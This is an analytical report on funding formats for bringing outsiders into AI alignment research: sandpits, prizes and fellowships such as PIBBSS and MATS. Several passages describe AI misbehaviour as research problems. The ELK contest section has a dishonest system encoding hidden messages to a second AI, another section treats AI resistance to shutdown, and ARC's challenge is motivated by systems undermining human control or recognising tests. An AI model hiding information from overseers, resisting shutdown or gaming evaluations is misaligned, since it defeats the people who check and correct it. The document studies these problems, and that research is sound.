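EPSRC calls the final stage real-time peer review. It avoids one weakness of an open call, where reviewers who each know one field have to judge a proposal that combines several from the written application alone. By Friday the mentors have spent days listening to the teams explain their fields to one another, and they can ask about anything that still doesn't make sense.

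The drawback is that mentors help judge ideas they helped shape. The Alignment Project deliberately kept those two jobs separate. Participants may also write what they think the mentors want. After one American Ideas Lab, a participant advised following the mentors' feedback even when you disagree with it, because that was the best way to get funded.

### What the evaluations found

EPSRC's own publicity is the weakest evidence. *The Ideas Experience*, its brochure about its sandpits since 2004, quotes an unnamed independent panel as finding a "universally positive impact for those attending". The quoted passage contains no figures and no comparison with researchers who didn't attend. The rest of the brochure is mainly success stories.

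Some of the stories still show how a sandpit can help. Christopher James, an expert in biomedical signals, met Sally Brailsford, who works on operational research, at a sandpit on mental health. They worked at the same university but had not known about each other's research. Their team began developing sensors that could warn psychiatric patients of an approaching crisis. Uwe Aickelin, whose team worked with psychologists and economists to build a computer simulation of a department store, said, "Without the IDEAS Factory there would never have been a project like this." That may well be true of this project, but EPSRC chose whom to quote, and Aickelin had applied because he already liked multidisciplinary work, so he might have found another such project.

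*Fostering interdisciplinary collaboration* (Soriano Redondo, 2024) is a more systematic evaluation of the two-day sandpits run by Circle U., an alliance of nine European universities. It draws on observation, surveys, focus groups and interviews. The sandpits had no set theme. In 2023, 14 of the 19 participants formed collaborations and wrote four proposals, three of which won seed money from the alliance. Almost all participants in both years reported more interest in interdisciplinary research.

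These are good results for a two-day meeting, but they cover only the first stage between a meeting and research progress. The organisers had picked people for their interest in interdisciplinary work, and the alliance that hosted the event also supplied the prize money. Soriano Redondo, who works at a member university, accepts that the longer-term outcomes need more research. The lack of a theme also affected what people proposed. One team, for example, combined architecture, a farm renovation and Japanese participatory practices. An alignment funder would need to set a problem to keep proposals relevant to alignment.

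*Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab* (Freeland, 2019) gives a fuller account of one such meeting, including what went wrong. NSF and NASA brought 29 scientists together for a week to work on the origin of life. Geologists, chemists, biologists and others formed teams, and the event led directly to five awards worth $8.9 million. One team set out to test whether evolution could happen without water. Freeland held the grant that paid for the scientists to attend, so this is an insider's account. Only nine of the 29 participants gave feedback, between 16 months and two years after the event, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

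Participants most often named their new colleagues, rather than the money, as the lasting benefit. But several felt that the organisers had built a community and then failed to maintain it. The two NSF projects started ten months after the workshop, and one participant complained that it was hard to prepare a research group without knowing when the money would arrive.

The mentors were less happy. All five said they hadn't understood how much time the job would take, or that they would have to become formal reviewers partway through. Some were frustrated that the rules then kept them out of projects they had helped to develop. An alignment sandpit could quickly have the same problem, because the field has a limited number of senior researchers and a sandpit bars its mentors from the most interesting work it produces. Organizers could easily explain this restriction to mentors at the start.

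Freeland also describes a proposal from the event that wasn't ready in time for the reserved funding and went through ordinary review instead. According to one of the organisers, reviewers criticised exactly what the Ideas Lab had encouraged, such as taking risks and proposing a bold new approach. If that is typical, sandpits fund work that an open call would reject. It is less clear whether they should. Even UKRI's specially trained reviewers doubted the methods of many interdisciplinary proposals, and a team formed at a sandpit has had less time than most to find the flaws in its plan.

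### When the funder narrows the choice

The most pointed criticism of sandpits is that the funder's requirements can restrict projects in the last two days, after participants have been encouraged to think freely. Maxwell, Benneworth and Siefkes studied a 2014 Norwegian sandpit, partly through interviews. Its facilitators encouraged participants to think beyond the usual limits of discipline or institution. But the money came from three technology programmes, and each funded project had to combine at least two of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. The English version of the call left out this requirement, and the organisers played it down in the first few days. Social scientists and humanities researchers then found that they could have only a minor role. One participant said that next time they would be less open-minded and aim for what the funder wanted.

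Maxwell and colleagues describe a similar case in Austria. The call for a sandpit on intelligent machines emphasised the human side of the subject, but the agency would fund only applied research that might lead to a product, which in effect excluded more humanistic projects.

Maxwell and colleagues want funders to become as open-minded as they ask participants to be, for instance by reserving some money for work across disciplines. The cases don't call for such a broad change. A funder with a mission is entitled to restrict what it pays for, and it will get more useful proposals if it does. The damage in Norway came mainly from revealing the restriction after people had spent days on ideas that could never win. The Research Council of Norway seems to have accepted this point. Its representative acknowledged the problem in an interview, and Maxwell and colleagues credit the council with trying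 to fix it in later events.

An alignment funder could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it invites philosophers to a sandpit on whether AI systems have goals, but its rules favour projects that deliver software or experiments within two years. By the end of the sandpit, the philosophers will have become advisers on other people's engineering projects. Before inviting them, the funder should check that it can pay for a purely conceptual project, and say so in the call.

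### Alignment workshops and hackathons

Alignment researchers also meet in looser formats. A research workshop usually gathers invited specialists for a few days of talks and joint work. At an unconference, participants set the agenda when they arrive. In a hackathon, small teams spend a day or a weekend building or testing something, often for a small prize. None of the experiments and evaluations above covered an alignment event, so they support only educated guesses about these formats.

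Hackathons look the least likely to mix fields if people choose their own teams. Even a five-week deadline seems to have pushed Harvard's researchers towards partners in their own specialty, and a weekend leaves far less time to learn how a stranger thinks. Organisers who want mixed teams will have to assign them. Hackathons are probably better for showing outsiders what alignment work involves, or for finding out who is good at it.

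A related weakness of unconferences is that people who can attend any session tend to choose ones they already understand, so a mathematician may spend three days with other mathematicians. Assigning people to groups of three for an hour or two each day would help, and would still leave them free to choose how to spend most of their time. The organisers could ask beforehand what each person works on and wants to learn, then group people who share a problem but use different methods.

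Research workshops are the format closest to a sandpit, and a funder could turn one into a sandpit by adding money. A suitable problem, described in the first section, is defining what it means for a learned reward to be robust to near-copies of the same answer. The funder could bring ten voting theorists and ten machine-learning researchers together for a few days and reserve £300,000 for the two or three best plans. It should pay within weeks, or at least fix the payment date in advance, so that the winners can prepare their research groups. Even a few thousand pounds for return visits would help the teams that didn't win, because the Harvard results suggest that less similar partners need longer to become productive. A later section covers how to keep such teams working well.

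Organisers should also plan the follow-up before the event. A count of projects on the last day mostly measures whether people did as the organisers asked. It would be more useful to find out two years later which teams still work together, what they have published and whether anyone else uses their work. Organisers should ask the applicants they turned away the same questions. They should also record who sat with whom and which other seating plans they could have used. These records take almost no effort to keep, and they would let an evaluator repeat the Scialog test on papers instead of proposals.

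## When do prizes draw useful work from outside a field?

In open calls and sandpits, funders choose people before seeing what they produce, whereas the sponsor of a challenge prize pays only those who pass its test. Entrants don't have to persuade a panel in advance that an odd combination of fields will work, so a prize avoids the stage at which interdisciplinary proposals did badly in Australia. But entrants have to cover their own costs, which limits who can take part.

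### Who can afford to enter

Suppose a prize is worth V, an entrant has probability p of winning it, and trying costs c. The entrant may also get some other benefit, worth b, such as publicity or new skills. Entering pays on average when

pV + b > c

For an economist with a 5 per cent chance of winning, a £100,000 prize is worth £5,000 on average. If a university already pays the economist's salary and the only cost is £1,000 of computing, entering is a good bet. A researcher between jobs with the same chance, who has to turn down £9,000 of paid work to enter, would lose £4,000 on average. Tripling that researcher's chance to 15 per cent makes entering profitable on average, but someone with rent to pay may not be able to risk an 85 per cent chance of winning nothing. Prizes therefore favour people with a salary, savings or free evenings, who aren't necessarily the people with the best ideas.

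Real odds can be worse, as on InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems with a cash reward. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 of its problems, which offered about $30,000 each and drew about ten submissions each. Companies accepted a solution to 49 of them, and 75 of roughly 1,640 submissions won, or one in 22. If each winner received the average award, an average submission earned about $1,350. Entrants reported spending 43 hours on average, so their expected return was about $32 an hour.

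Winners put in 112 hours on average and losers 33. At those rates, entrants spent about 61,000 hours in total, or 34 working years. The companies kept their costs down because the losers, who put in about 86 per cent of that time, earned nothing.

### Do outsiders do better?

Scientists at the companies that posted problems on InnoCentive had already tried to solve most of them, sometimes for years. InnoCentive's staff then helped the scientists write a two- or three-page description of each problem that people in other fields could follow, with criteria for success. The companies judged submissions without knowing who had sent them.

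Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their expertise, and got 320 usable replies. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, after adjusting for hours spent, familiarity with similar problems and differences in who chose to submit.

The evidence is thin, since the sample included only 39 winners and the standard error was about half the size of the effect. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the result was no longer significant at the usual thresholds. Entrants also rated the problem's distance from their own field after the contest, and winners may like to remember it as greater than it was. Women were more likely than men to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani link to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment, but only seven of the 39 winners were women.

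Even if the effect is real, it was found in problems that insiders had already failed to solve. Outsiders have an advantage there because the familiar methods haven't worked. The result is much weaker evidence about problems that specialists have barely started on, and alignment has many of these.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners built partly or entirely on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. Winners also tended to list fewer scientific interests than losers, although this pattern was weak. The typical successful outsider was probably a specialist who recognised that methods from their own field could solve the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve a problem in chemical engineering.

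That is interdisciplinary in the strict sense, but it involves little collaboration, since only about one entrant in ten worked in a team. A prize can bring a method into a field without retaining the researcher who contributed it, who may return to physics after winning.

How widely a sponsor should open a contest depends on the problem. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, describes a study by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani of 9,661 online software contests. Adding competitors reduced the effort each one made, because everyone's chance of winning fell, but it also produced more independent attempts, which raised the best score on problems that needed several kinds of knowledge. On simpler problems, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts. This favours opening interdisciplinary alignment problems to everyone and inviting only a few specialists for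 routine ones.

### Medals, publicity and other reasons to enter

If most entrants lose money, the other benefits must matter a great deal. The longest record comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's yearly competitions from 1839 to 1939, matching 15,032 competing inventions to British patents. Doubling the number of awards brought in 33 per cent more entrants, and patents rose as well.

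The effect on patents also appeared in years when a fixed rotation determined the prize categories, so it is unlikely to have arisen because the society chose subjects that already excited inventors. The extra inventions did not seem to displace work on other subjects. Medals had a larger effect than money, probably because manufacturers could advertise them to farmers.

*Prestige and Profit* reports less encouraging results from several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, whereas the agricultural society's entrants could have both. Prizes seem to work best when they add to rewards people already want.

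An academic's career depends on publications and the respect of their own discipline. An economics department may never have heard of an alignment prize, so winning one does little for an economist's career. Sponsors could help by letting entrants publish freely and recruiting a few well-known economists as judges.

Modern prizes also attract people for reasons other than the money. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares economic theory with the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize was worth, whereas in theory a prize should attract an efficient amount of effort. Three teams each spent more than they could have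 won. Many entrants cared little about winning and wanted publicity, new markets or fun. They included people from finance, computer science and the life sciences.

The organisers of the fuel-economy contest had planned a single race for one class of vehicle, but partway through they split the contest into two divisions and added two more races. Alignment is harder to measure than fuel economy, so organisers of an alignment prize should expect to rewrite their rules too. Murray also warned that sponsors tend to budget for the prize money and forget the cost of running the contest.

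None of this shows what would have happened without a prize. Challenge Works has designed and run more than 100 prizes and has an incentive to report that they work, but it acknowledges a lack of robust evidence. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found little quantitative evidence of the effect of prizes on innovation.

The best recent experiment addresses the narrower question of how splitting the prize money affects entries. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a randomised trial within a contest for software to help small Mexican healthcare providers share medical equipment. Some participants competed for a single $15,000 prize, and others for the same sum split among the ten best entries. About a third of each group submitted something, and average quality was similar, but judges rated the single-prize entries as more novel. The difference came almost entirely from teams,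 whose entries were rated about 25 per cent more novel under the single prize.

A funder who wants bold ideas from mixed teams should therefore prefer one large prize, though it also puts off people who can't afford to lose. A two-stage contest could encourage bold ideas without putting those people off. The first round would take a weekend to enter, the best ten teams would each get a few thousand pounds to develop their ideas, and there would be one large prize at the end.

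### What alignment's prizes bought

Alignment's early prizes had broad topics. In 2017, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano offered $5,000 for good work of any kind on alignment. They received more than 40 entries and tripled the money, which went to six winners. The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries, and the prize ended in 2019. The organisers had found that it lacked prestige and took up too much of their time.

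Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a far larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Suppose an AI system predicts what a security camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A thief steals the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture. The system may represent the theft internally, and the problem is how to train it to report the theft. The obvious method, rewarding answers that people judge correct, may fail because a system that reports what a person watching the camera would believe can do just as well in training as one that reports the truth.

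In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) required entrants to propose a training method that survived every counterexample it had published. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it forced ARC to invent a new counterexample. It would earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

For example, several entrants suggested rewarding the system when a second AI found its answers useful, because they expected true answers to carry more information. ARC objected that a dishonest system could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. Some entrants then restricted the wording and required consistent answers, so ARC had to imagine a subtler code, hidden in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Those entrants won prizes even though ARC had still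 found a way their proposals could fail.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. More than a quarter of proposals won money, compared with one in 22 on InnoCentive, although the average payout per entry was almost the same. Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC also acknowledged making "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly inconsistent standards.

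The contest was poor value as a way of solving the problem. But ARC also wanted people to understand its research well enough to contribute, and the contest probably did better at that. Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member who wasn't eligible for the money, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000. He came away with a better grasp of the problem but no solution worth getting excited about. Jacob Hilton, a first-round winner, now works at ARC and helps run its latest contest. Hilton might have ended up there anyway, and a fellowship might have taught the same skills for less.

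Later contests were narrower. The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered a pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to recite the familiar version. The organisers gave eleven tasks the smallest award, $5,000, and made no larger awards. Other people could use the tasks, and Google researchers later tested a bigger model on all eleven. They found that the original pattern did not hold on six of them, where performance fell with size at first and then recovered.

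The AI Alignment Awards, which their organisers advertised as $100,000 research contests, posed conceptual problems, including how to design a capable AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the winners, borrowed an idea from decision theory. People can lack a preference between two options without being exactly indifferent, in which case slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Thornley proposed training AI systems to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, which should leave them unwilling to give anything up to change the timing. Thornley and others have since trained small agents this way in simple simulations. This is about as good an outcome as one can expect from a conceptual prize, although it is a long way from a method for today's largest models.

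Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, also drew work from economics with a 2023 contest for essays that challenged its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy was in effect judging criticism of its own views, which is awkward, but few others would have paid for that criticism.

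SafeBench, a competition that the Center for AI Safety concluded in 2025, split $250,000 among eight tests of AI safety. Two of the winners were Cybench, which measures hacking skill, and AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Developers and government testers have used both. However, machine-learning and security researchers built them, and such researchers already have a reason to build these tests because they make good papers. The prize probably did more to reward work that would have happened anyway than to prompt new work, and it brought in little from distant fields.

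### The problem of keeping score

The main objection to alignment prizes is that nobody has an easy and trustworthy test of whether an AI system is aligned. Judges would therefore award the money based on whatever they can score, and an entry that only makes a model look honest could beat one that makes it more honest.

*A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, by Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, considers inventions whose desirable features are hard to specify fully in advance. In their model, as Challenge Works summarises it, entrants who compete only for cash meet the measurable target and neglect the rest. The remedy is to let winners keep their patents, because customers will pay for the qualities that the rules left out. This won't help much in alignment, where customers can't see many of the most important qualities.

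The best approach is to offer prizes only for the parts of the problem that have a good test. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and it is often easier to check than a proposed solution. A computer can check a formal proof, and other researchers can rerun the analysis of a dataset. A sponsor can also define a smaller problem with a clear score, as ARC did in 2026.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in some rare situation. Testing the system on many inputs might miss that situation, and a capable system might recognise the test. ARC therefore hopes to calculate a network's behaviour directly from its weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets the simplest version of this task. Entrants receive small networks with random weights and estimate their average outputs over random inputs,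 within a fixed limit on computation. Their estimates should be more accurate than those from simply running each network many times.

AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, automatically scores each entry on its error and how much computation it uses. The planned prizes for the second phase total $100,000, with $80,000 going to the three best scores. Final rankings are based on networks that entrants have never seen, so tuning an entry to the public examples shouldn't help.

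The first phase attracted a lot of work. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an August 2026 review by a participant, cites one entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions. It also reports that two teams independently estimated the average using the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced directions, a promising import from mathematics related to error-correcting codes. Participants also usefully showed that the gain from the organisers' own method fell from 46-fold in networks with four layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32.

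But entries could score well without contributing a useful idea. The best published entries mostly used cleverer ways of running the network on samples, an approach ARC had hoped to get away from. The leaders had far smaller errors but published nothing. According to the census, "score prizes reward silence". The organisers had also produced the reference answers by sampling, and the leaders' estimates were so close to those answers that the census could not establish whether the leaders had found a new technique or had begun to match random errors in the answers.

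ARC had partly anticipated this with a separate prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour entries that explain why a method works, and ARC chooses the winner at its own discretion. Human judgement is easier to defend here than in the ELK contest, because the judges start with the highest-scoring entries and already know that those methods work. The split between the two prizes looks wrong, though, because an anonymous trick that wins $50,000 does ARC less good than a clear explanation that wins $20,000. ARC could require a public write-up before paying any prize.

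A larger doubt is whether solving the small problem will help with alignment. Random networks haven't learned anything, so they have no goals to hide. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will extend, one step of training at a time, to trained ones. No contest score can measure whether ARC is right, and a sponsor who chooses problems mainly because they are easy to score could pay for years of progress on the wrong ones.

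### When AI systems write the entries

The entry condition pV + b > c was a useful filter while c was large, because people rarely spent 40 hours on an idea they thought was hopeless. If an AI system can write a plausible proposal for £5, a £5,000 prize is worth entering whenever the chance of winning is better than one in a thousand. A low entry cost helps the researcher between jobs, who no longer has to give up three months' pay, but it can easily overwhelm the judges. At an hour each, one person would need about five weeks to read ELK's 197 proposals and more than five years to read ten thousand.

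Automatic scoring works much better for large numbers of entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in a contest on visual puzzles. But entrants and their AI systems can exploit automatic scoring. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has no connection with ARC Prize, encouraged the use of AI in its own 2026 contest and warned that its tool for counting computation was "definitely hackable". AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the organisers then banned calculations outside that tool for the second phase and cut each team's daily submissions from 50 to 10.

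ARC's prize for ideas sensibly requires entrants to disclose how much of their code and explanation came from AI, and to label as guesswork any explanation they haven't checked. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), another contest open to anyone, set aside the first half of November to validate results and review technical reports. Sponsors should budget for this kind of checking from the start.

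A less obvious problem is that AI use may make the entries more alike. Open contests work on hard problems because many people try different things. If a thousand entrants all ask the same few AI models for ideas, they may produce far fewer independent attempts. One participant in ARC's contest said that AI had done most of the work, and regretted not understanding the problem well enough to suggest ideas from outside computer science. That is only one person's experience, but an interdisciplinary prize is meant to attract such ideas.

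Sponsors with a good automatic test may not need outside entrants. Anthropic found that the best method its AI agents devised for reducing deception in a model scored higher than ideas from experienced researchers. A company that can run such agents has less reason to pay outsiders to run them. It could instead offer prizes for new tests and for cases where the winning method fails. A philosopher or a security researcher might well think of a form of deception that the original test didn't cover.

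A small deposit would again filter out some careless entries in contests that people have to judge. In Taylor's 1995 model of research contests, which Challenge Works summarises, unlimited entry wastes effort, so an entry fee or a shortlist works better. A sponsor could charge £50 per entry and return it if the entry passes a basic check. Someone submitting a thousand careless entries would risk losing £50,000, but the deposit would barely affect someone with one serious idea.

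## Do fellowships turn researchers from other fields into alignment researchers?

A prize can lead a physicist to apply their methods to alignment, but the physicist may then leave the field. Fellowships are meant to get such researchers to stay. Most evaluations count how many fellows remain in the field, although some of them would have entered it without a fellowship.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

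The best causal evidence comes from American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health scores applications for its postdoctoral fellowships and mostly funds them in order of score, so researchers can compare applicants on either side of the cut-off. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) used this comparison on applications from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20 per cent.

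A fellow can publish an extra paper and still leave research. NBER Digest (2018) describes a long-standing worry that fellowships keep PhDs in science for only a few years. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* examined people who applied to the NIH between 1996 and 2008. Fellowships raised their chance of later winning any NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and their chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. At the R01 rates, the NIH funds 16 to 22 fellowships for each additional independent researcher.

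The effect is probably this small because rejected applicants had good alternatives. According to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, they could take a position on a mentor's grant, join a training grant, apply to a foundation or apply again. Many would have been doing similar research the next year with other funding.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that researchers who narrowly missed an NIH grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one, despite receiving $0.29 million less from the NIH on average over the first five years. Some of the near-miss group may have left science, and those who stayed may have been the more determined ones, so the result does little to show that rejection itself helps. It is still a good reason not to assume that a field loses everyone its fellowships turn away.

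These results apply only loosely to alignment. NIH applicants were already biomedical researchers, so the studies measure whether a fellowship keeps people in their field, not whether it moves them into a new one. An alignment fellowship could matter more to a philosopher's career, because a philosopher who is rejected seldom has a supervisor with another alignment post to offer. But it also has less time to have an effect, since alignment fellowships usually last about three months, while an NIH fellowship can last three years.

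### PIBBSS: other fields, alignment mentors

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the alignment fellowship aimed most directly at researchers from other fields. Since 2022 it has paired researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour with mentors who work on alignment.

PIBBSS began with 20 fellows. About five were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, one from chemistry and one from computational social science. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before starting their projects. The organisers judged that at least six to ten made interesting research progress, and that the programme had a significant counterfactual effect on 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand.

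The organisers were evaluating their own programme, so the mentors' answers are more useful. In the survey, mentors compared the fellowship with other uses of their time, which is a harder test than whether they enjoyed it. This comparison matters because experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a programme that wasted their summers could easily do more harm than good. Of the ten mentors who replied, six called the fellowship a better use of their time and two called it equally good.

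| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Time together | Optional office in Prague | Six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Mentors' view | 8 of 10 said at least as good a use of their time | Good use of their time overall | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher |
| Main changes | First round | Progress reports, residency, public symposium | Longer residency, dedicated programme director |

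The first round's main failure was that little of the research reached anyone else by the end of the summer. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes how the organisers tried to fix this in the second round. Fellows submitted a report at the start, middle and end of the project, then presented their work at a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organisers were much happier with the results. Deadlines probably helped, but the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new structure.

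The organisers had also complained in 2022 that academic incentives pushed fellows towards papers when a forum post would have spread their ideas sooner. This complaint is less convincing, because a philosophy department gives little credit for a forum post, and a fellow who needs an academic job to continue will need the paper.

Some fellows also knew too little machine learning to connect their ideas to the way engineers train AI systems. An evolutionary biologist may know a lot about how selection shapes behaviour, but needs to understand training to work out how far the two are alike. The organisers planned to teach more machine learning and, for projects on current systems, to favour applicants with some experience of it. Both changes are sensible, though they would make the fellows a little more like the researchers already in the field, which the programme was meant to broaden.

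PIBBSS also struggled to recruit from law, political theory and institutional economics, and most of the 2023 projects still concerned natural systems. This gap matters because these disciplines study how people who disagree can settle on common rules, which is much of the social problem in alignment.

One exception is Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, who wrote a paper on using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, together with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. The paper is governance research, not a training method, but its proposal would give developers a financial reason to solve the technical problem.

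The 2023 PIBBSS fellows later published on AI risk, taught university courses on AI safety and joined other safety programmes. The next year, PIBBSS helped Matthew Clarke move from biomedical research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Clarke worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that these features tend to appear together in uneven patterns rather than independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found a line of alignment research that fitted existing expertise and planned to continue it. Other alumni include a neuroscientist now at Anthropic and a philosopher at the University of North Carolina still working in both fields, according to PrincInt (the new name of the organisation behind PIBBSS).

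These careers show that the move is possible. They don't show how often it happens, because an organisation naturally picks its best examples.

PIBBSS has continued and become more expensive. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the 2025 fellowship. If the grants paid for about 20 fellows, the programme's usual target, they came to roughly $84,000 each. If the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of them, as the organisers estimated for 2022, the cost per person affected was about $140,000.

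The 2026 summer round took place in London. PIBBSS (2026) has opened its first winter round, also for about 20 people, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Its list of relevant fields now also includes linguistics, media studies and the humanities. Applicants don't need a project in mind, since interviewers help them develop one and find a mentor. This is fairer to newcomers than the Alignment Project's requirement that applicants describe a research problem in 500 words.

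### MATS: larger and more technical

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. That is roughly four times the total number of PIBBSS alumni since 2022. Its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The round that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects (MATS, 2026).

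In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, including 29 per cent who were doing so independently. Since most alumni didn't reply, the true share among all those surveyed could have been as low as 36 per cent. About two-thirds of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

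The stipend seems to have mattered less to respondents than their peers and mentors. Three in ten would have come without any stipend, while 82 per cent said their peers provided a significant part of the value and 72 per cent said the same of mentors. Only a fifth had a doctorate, so most had less expertise from another discipline than a typical PIBBSS fellow. Changing fields also had a drawback for one respondent, who said that leaving to work on something unrelated to their doctorate had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor.

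*The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. When a programme is this selective, its selection rules largely determine which fields its participants come from.

### What MATS selects for

MATS (2026), an unusually candid analysis of those rules from May 2026, examined five rounds of applications and mentors' ratings of the people who got in. It names no author, but MATS staff almost certainly wrote it, because it relies on internal records and attributes one data-labelling step to "Sanyu". Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*. A stray note about saving something to "project memory" suggests that an AI system helped write the analysis. Its written summaries don't always match its tables, so it is safer to rely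 on the tables.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted which applicants got in but not how well they did afterwards. Its measure of how well the test predicted admission was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher test score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5. In three successive cohorts, the coding test's AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Its correlations with mentors' later ratings were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

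Coding skill may still matter for alignment research. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and those admitted with weak coding scores probably had other strengths, which would raise their ratings and hide any benefit of coding skill. Each comparison also included only 57 to 71 fellows, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the test clearly favored programmers, and there was no sign that it found better researchers, so MATS is right to want to give it less weight.

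The rest of the application was not much better as a guide. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) combined the coding test with education, experience and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores. The usual measure of success is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (variation the model fails to explain / total variation)

R-squared was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 in the three cohorts. The accompanying text gives it as below 0.25 in all three, which is wrong for the second and third. Even the correct figures overstate how informative the applications were, because any model fits a small group partly by chance. Five useless pieces of information on each of 57 people would produce an R-squared of about 0.09 on average, slightly more than the first cohort's result. Nine on each of 55 people would produce about 0.17.

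Mentors rated fellows separately on skill in their field, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in their ratings came from a single overall impression. If a biologist did excellent research but knew little about alignment, the ratings might not show the difference.

### The discount for distant experience

The scoring formula matters most for people from other fields. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied. AI models graded their materials, and roughly the top 600 went on to apply to particular mentors or research streams. MATS made about 120 offers. On the empirical track, which covers work based on experiments, each applicant's score was:

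score = 0.50 × *m* × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50 per cent of the technical part, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. The multiplier *m* was 1 if an applicant's research experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

Suppose a neuroscientist scores 9 out of 10 for research, 9 for mathematics, 5 for software, 3 for machine learning and 7 for soft skills. The total would be 7.2, but the discount for distant experience reduces it to 5.4. A recent graduate with directly relevant experience who scores 6 for research, 5 for mathematics and 7 for everything else gets 6.4, and so ranks above the neuroscientist.

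The discount is reasonable for a mentor who needs a finished experiment in 12 weeks, but it is a poor rule for a programme that wants new ideas from other fields, because it penalises applicants for the different background that makes them interesting. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) describes two such multipliers in the policy and governance tracks, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance, so an anthropologist could lose marks on both.

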